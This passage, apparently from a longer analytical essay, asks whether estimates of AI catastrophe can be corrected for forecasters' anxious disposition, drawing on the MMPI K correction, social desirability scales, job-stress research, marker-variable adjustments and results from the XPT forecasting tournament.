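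A reliable score can fail in the same way if it measures something slightly different from disposition. In *Resting‐State EEG Aperiodic Activity and Negative Affective Vulnerability*, trait anxiety and neuroticism correlated at 0.68 among 164 people, although the two scales are meant to measure closely related traits. If an anxiety score correlated with a forecaster's general gloominess at 0.68, it would work no better than a score with a reliability of 0.46, leaving a correlation of 0.35.

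The error can also exaggerate the role of anxiety, because whichever explanation researchers measure badly will seem weaker than it is. If they controlled for people's views of governments using only a few rough questions, anxiety would appear to explain some of what those views had caused.

Adding forecasters would not solve this, because a bigger sample makes researchers surer of a correlation that the noisy measure failed to remove. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with a reliability of 0.4, the chance of wrongly finding a separate effect was 20% with 120 people and 76% with 30,000, even though they had assumed weaker relationships in the larger sample. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate how much error each measure contains and allow for it. To estimate the error from the data, researchers usually need several measures of both anxiety and belief for every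 forecaster. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that studies need surprisingly large samples to detect a separate effect once the model allows for error, and it would be hard to recruit that many experts on nuclear war.

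## How adjustments for disposition have fared where answers could be checked

Nobody can check an adjusted estimate of AI catastrophe against the outcome. But psychologists have made the same kind of correction since the 1940s, and they can often check it against something outside the questionnaire, such as a hospital diagnosis, a spouse's description or an honest answer from the same person.

### The K correction

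People taking the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) mark a long list of statements as true or false of themselves, and clinicians score the answers on scales for depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. Some patients play down their symptoms and score as healthy, while some healthy people describe themselves so harshly that they score as ill. The test's developers wanted to measure these tendencies and correct the clinical scores for them.

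Alperin (1995), in *Development of a K-correction Factor for the MMPI-A*, traces their attempts. In 1945 Paul Meehl built a scale called N to measure "plus-getting", the tendency to score high on such tests. He looked for items that healthy people with abnormal results answered differently from patients with matching results. N reduced the number of healthy people the test classed as ill. But Meehl and his colleague Hathaway found that it was "loaded with genuine psychiatric factors", so it made some gravely ill patients look much healthier than they were. An average of control hazards has the same fault if it reflects Ana's fragility view.

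Their replacement, K, measures defensiveness. Meehl and Hathaway took 50 patients who had normal results but seemed to be presenting themselves too favourably, and picked 22 items that these patients answered differently from the general population. Severely depressed and schizophrenic patients still tended to look too healthy, so they added eight more items. In 1948 they and McKinley tried adding various multiples of K to each clinical scale, and kept whichever best separated patients with the relevant diagnosis from the general population:

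**corrected score = raw score + w × K**

McKinley, Hathaway and Meehl set the weight, w, at 1.0 for schizophrenia, 0.5 for hypochondria and 0.2 for mania. They left some scales alone because no multiple of K helped. Removing a forecaster's intercept is nearly the same calculation, except that it subtracts the intercept times the AI loading, where they added K times w. Unlike someone adjusting AI catastrophe estimates, they could choose w by looking at who was actually ill. They warned that their weights were the best ones only for their own sample, but the company that printed the score sheets built the weights into them the same year.

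Later researchers checked corrected and uncorrected scores against other evidence. Alperin's review covers these comparisons, among others:

| People tested | Evidence used as a check | Effect of the K correction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatients, 1948 | Hospital diagnosis | No significant improvement |
| Psychiatric inpatients, 1962 | Diagnosis by staff who hadn't seen the test results | None |
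| Air Force trainees, 1984 | Referral for emotional or behavioural problems | Slightly better at spotting referred trainees, slightly worse at clearing the rest |
| Inpatients and normal adults, 1989 | Whether the person was a patient | Same accuracy overall |
| Adults, some in marriage counselling, 1990 | Ratings by the person's spouse | Weaker agreement |

The Air Force result is typical. Adding K raised average scores among psychiatric outpatients, medical patients and healthy people alike, so the corrected test identified more of the ill but also mislabelled more of the healthy. Clinicians could probably get much the same effect by lowering the cutoff for an abnormal score. The checks relied on hospital diagnoses, which can be wrong, and errors in them could hide a small real improvement.

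One experiment favoured K. Nakamura tested college students when they arrived and again when the university had sent them to a disciplinary committee, which gave them a strong reason to look good. Their uncorrected scores changed significantly between the two tests but their corrected scores didn't, so the correction seems able to remove the effect of a temporary wish to make a good impression. Steadier scores aren't necessarily more accurate, however, and an adjusted AI estimate could stay the same from one survey to the next and still be wrong.

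The weights also depend on who takes the test. In 1963 Heilbrun derived quite different weights for college students, including a negative one for hysteria, and they held up when he tested them on other students. If the right weights also vary among groups of forecasters, an AI loading estimated from superforecasters could be wrong for AI researchers, and there would be no diagnoses to correct it with.

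Alperin tried to find weights for teenagers by comparing 1,620 from the general population with 122 psychiatric inpatients. With a cut-off of 65, the uncorrected test correctly classified 71% of the patients and 70% of the others. With the best weights Alperin could find, the figures were 72% and 68%. The correction probably made so little difference because the two groups had similar K scores, averaging 12.7 for the patients and 12.1 for the others. A weight of 0.8, which Alperin chose for one of the scales, therefore adds only about half a point more to the patients' average score than to the others'. But it changes individual scores a great deal, adding 8 points for a teenager with a K score of 10 and 20 points for one with a K score of 25.

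Correcting for disposition could have the same result. Forecasters who are right about AI may have much the same mix of temperaments as those who are wrong. In that case the correction would change many estimates substantially without making them more accurate on average.

### What happened to K in later editions

In 1995 Alperin still recommended correcting adults' scores, mainly because most research on what the scores meant had used corrected ones. Researchers can therefore keep using a correction that the evidence no longer supports because other work depends on it.

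*Effects of Two MMPI-2 Validity Scales on Basic Scale Relations* tested the MMPI-2 on 692 psychiatric inpatients. Corrected scores agreed no better with clinicians' ratings and the patients' other self-reports than uncorrected scores did. Excluding patients who answered similar questions inconsistently seems to have been more useful. For catastrophe estimates, this would mean checking whether a person's answers contradict one another before trying to correct for temperament.

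Pearson, the company that sells the test, now tells users that K "does not enhance validity" and in some cases weakens it. Score reports for the second edition still include corrected scores, with uncorrected ones optional. According to Pearson, the restructured version, the MMPI-2-RF, has no K correction. The newest edition, the MMPI-3, keeps K, and Pearson lists it among the scales for detecting people who underreport their problems. Clinicians can still use it as a warning when they interpret the other scores.

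The restructured scales are also the best evidence here that separating out a general component can help. Auke Tellegen found that general distress, which he called demoralization, ran through all the old clinical scales. He gave it its own scale and built new scales around what was distinctive in each of the old ones. Pearson says the new scales match related measures at least as well as the old ones did and are much better at telling different problems apart. Pearson sells the test, but the method differs from the K correction in ways that could explain a better result. Tellegen changed the questions that make up each scale instead of adding a multiple of one noisy score to another. He also kept the general component as a separate score, so a clinician can see how distressed a person is as well as what is particular to them.

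### Job applicants who want to look good

Employers who give personality tests have the opposite worry to readers of AI forecasts, because applicants have an incentive to claim that they are calm and hard-working. Many questionnaires therefore include a social desirability scale, which lists virtues that few people can honestly claim, such as never being late. Employers can mark down applicants who claim too many.

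Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss pooled the research on social desirability scales in 1996. Scores on the scales did not predict job performance, and removing them from scores on the five main personality traits did not change how well those traits predicted performance. The scales also measured some real differences between people. Those who scored high tended to be more emotionally stable and conscientious, so someone who claims to be hardly ever upset may be telling the truth.

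Pooled correlations with job performance can't show whether a correction works for any one person. In 1999, Ellingson, Sackett and Hough tested this with people who had completed a personality inventory both honestly and while trying to look good. They compared each person's corrected score with their honest one and found that the correction did a poor job of recovering the honest scores.

A correction can fail in this way even if it gets a group's average right. Suppose anxiety raises one forecaster's log-odds by 2 and leaves another's unchanged, and a reader subtracts 1 from both. Their average log-odds is now correct, but the first forecaster's odds are still 2.7 times too high, and the second's, which were right to begin with, are 2.7 times too low.

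Researchers probably can't get a reliable answer by asking an anxious forecaster to estimate the risk from AI as a calm person would. The nearest equivalent might be to ask people to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics before and after they are treated for anxiety. If their AI estimates fell by about as much as the correction had predicted, this would be better evidence for the correction than correlations are. The researchers would need many patients with opinions about AI catastrophe, and a comparison group who gave estimates on the same dates, in case the news had changed everyone's mind.

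### Negative affectivity in research on job stress

The disposition at issue in job-stress research is negative affectivity, a lasting tendency to feel distressed and to see oneself and the world in a bad light. It is very close to trait anxiety. Researchers often ask employees how demanding their work is and how well they feel, and those who report heavy demands usually report more symptoms. But someone high in negative affectivity may complain about both, whatever the job is like.

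Burke, Brief and George argued in 1993 that this tendency can inflate the link between reported stress and reported ill health, and that researchers should take account of it. The usual way is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates the link among people with the same level of negative affectivity. Suppose that reported stress and symptoms correlate at 0.4, and that each correlates at 0.5 with negative affectivity. The partial correlation is

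**(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2**

Half of the apparent effect of the job has gone. If negative affectivity was only colouring people's answers, the correction has removed a bias.

Spector, Zapf, Chen and Frese objected to this adjustment in 2000, arguing that negative affectivity may be part of how stress does its damage. A bad job may make a person more negative, and negative people may end up in worse jobs, create more conflict at work or react more strongly to the same pressure. In these cases the partial correlation of 0.2 is too low, because adjusting for negative affectivity removes some of the real effect of work stress along with any bias.

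Judge, Erez and Thoresen replied the same year that researchers should keep including negative affectivity and also measure self-deception. Leaving a trait out can also mislead researchers, who may then blame the job for complaints that come from the person. Both sides could accept the figure of 0.2 and still disagree about what it means, because they disagreed about what causes what.

The disagreement about Ana has the same form, but job-stress researchers can ask a supervisor or a trained observer how heavy the workload is and see whether negative employees' complaints match. Readers of AI forecasts have no equivalent observer for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

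### Subtracting an unrelated question's correlation

Lindell and Whitney proposed a cheaper check in 2001 for surveys in which one person answers all the questions. The researcher includes a marker variable, a question with no logical connection to at least one of the subjects under study. If answers to it still correlate with the other answers, the likely cause is something about how people fill in questionnaires. The researcher then adjusts the correlation of interest, r, using the marker's correlation, m:

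**adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)**

If nuclear and AI estimates correlate at 0.5 and a marker correlates with both at 0.1, the adjusted correlation is 0.44. The adjustment changes a correlation across a group, not one person's estimate, but it depends on the same idea as a control hazard.

The formula is exact only if the bias affects the marker as strongly as it affects the other questions. Suppose people's reasons for worrying about AI and about nuclear war truly correlate at 0.3, and a general tendency accounts for 36% of the variance in each answer. The observed correlation is then 0.55.

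| Marker question | Its correlation with the others | Adjusted correlation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As open to the tendency as the other questions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half as open to it | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| As open to it, but also linked at 0.2 to people's real reasons | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Gloom hardly affects estimates of something like the colour of the next car, so that marker would probably be in the second row, and the adjustment would remove too little. A hazard such as engineered pandemics would be in the third row, and the adjustment would remove more than half of a real connection.

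Richardson, Simmering and Sturman tested this technique and two others in 2009 on several hundred thousand simulated data sets, for which they knew the right answers. Some data sets had no shared bias, some had a bias that affected all the questions equally, and others had one that affected them unequally. They did not recommend any of the techniques for correcting results, and in many cases researchers would have done better to leave the correlations uncorrected. These findings depend on the conditions they chose to simulate, but one would expect a shared bias to affect estimates for asteroids, nuclear war and AI unequally.

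### Catastrophe forecasters' record on questions with known outcomes

The nearest evidence on catastrophe forecasts comes from the 38 short-range XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated forecasters' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

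This bears indirectly on disposition. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so participants who inflated the chance of every bad event should have scored worse on them. If the people with high long-term estimates did this, they should have been less accurate overall, but they weren't. Disposition may therefore have little effect on short-range questions, though it could still affect long-range ones.

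But the evidence is weak. With about 160 participants, researchers can distinguish a correlation from zero only if it is larger than roughly 0.15, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14, which is too small to detect. The scores were also close together, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

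The direction of the errors is more informative than the overall scores:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Probability given to the result AI achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | It happened |
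| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. This is a reason not to treat their lower risk estimates as a neutral baseline for correcting other people's, although underestimating AI's performance in a mathematics contest doesn't show that they also underestimated the risk of catastrophe.

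The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. Progress in climate technology, such as cheap hydrogen, is good news, so pessimism can't explain this pattern. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so people may just expect their own subject to move quickly. If so, this habit would raise an AI expert's estimate for AI catastrophe but not their estimates for control hazards, so those estimates would not reveal it.

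Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most concerned about AI risk were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who proposed personality tests thought neuroticism might explain this. An anxious person and a calm one can agree about next year's computing costs and still feel very differently about the year 2100. An ordinary disagreement about what those costs will eventually lead to could also explain it, like the disagreement about society's response to danger in the 2023 project. The result doesn't favour either explanation, though it does mean short-range questions would make poor controls, because they can't be used to measure a disposition that hardly affects them.

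The same commenter suspected that another trait, openness to unusual ideas, mattered more than anxiety. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who spent months arguing about the end of the world may have been an unusual group. Openness might make a person take AI or engineered viruses more seriously without changing their view of asteroids, which people already accept as a danger. This would fit the two groups' near-identical answers on natural extinction. It remains a guess, because nobody gave the participants a personality test.

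The participants who were best at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe, not just for AI. This finding looks the most favourable to correcting for disposition. Gloomy people would produce this result if they assumed that everyone else was as worried as they were, which would also explain why the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's worry.

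Simple arithmetic would also make worried forecasters look worse at guessing other people's estimates. Suppose the median estimate for some catastrophe is 1%, and everyone guesses that it is halfway between its true value and their own estimate. A forecaster at 20% guesses 10.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points too high, while one at 0.1% guesses 0.55%, which is 0.45 points too low. Both made the same mistake, but the worried forecaster's error is about twenty times larger in percentage points. In log-odds the errors are about 2.5 and 0.6, so it is only about four times larger. Part of the pattern could therefore come from how researchers measure the errors.

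Another commenter pointed to a few forecasters who had done well in a 2023 contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus. Their estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's. The commenter admitted that these were only a few cases, and that their own worry about AI might have led them to notice these ones.

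The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and some will bear on disposition more directly because they concern bad events. They cover the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, for which both groups predicted about two, and whether nuclear weapons will have caused large numbers of casualties. Participants who are gloomy about everything should have given high figures for both. Researchers could then check whether lowering those figures according to how high each person's estimates generally are would have made them more accurate.
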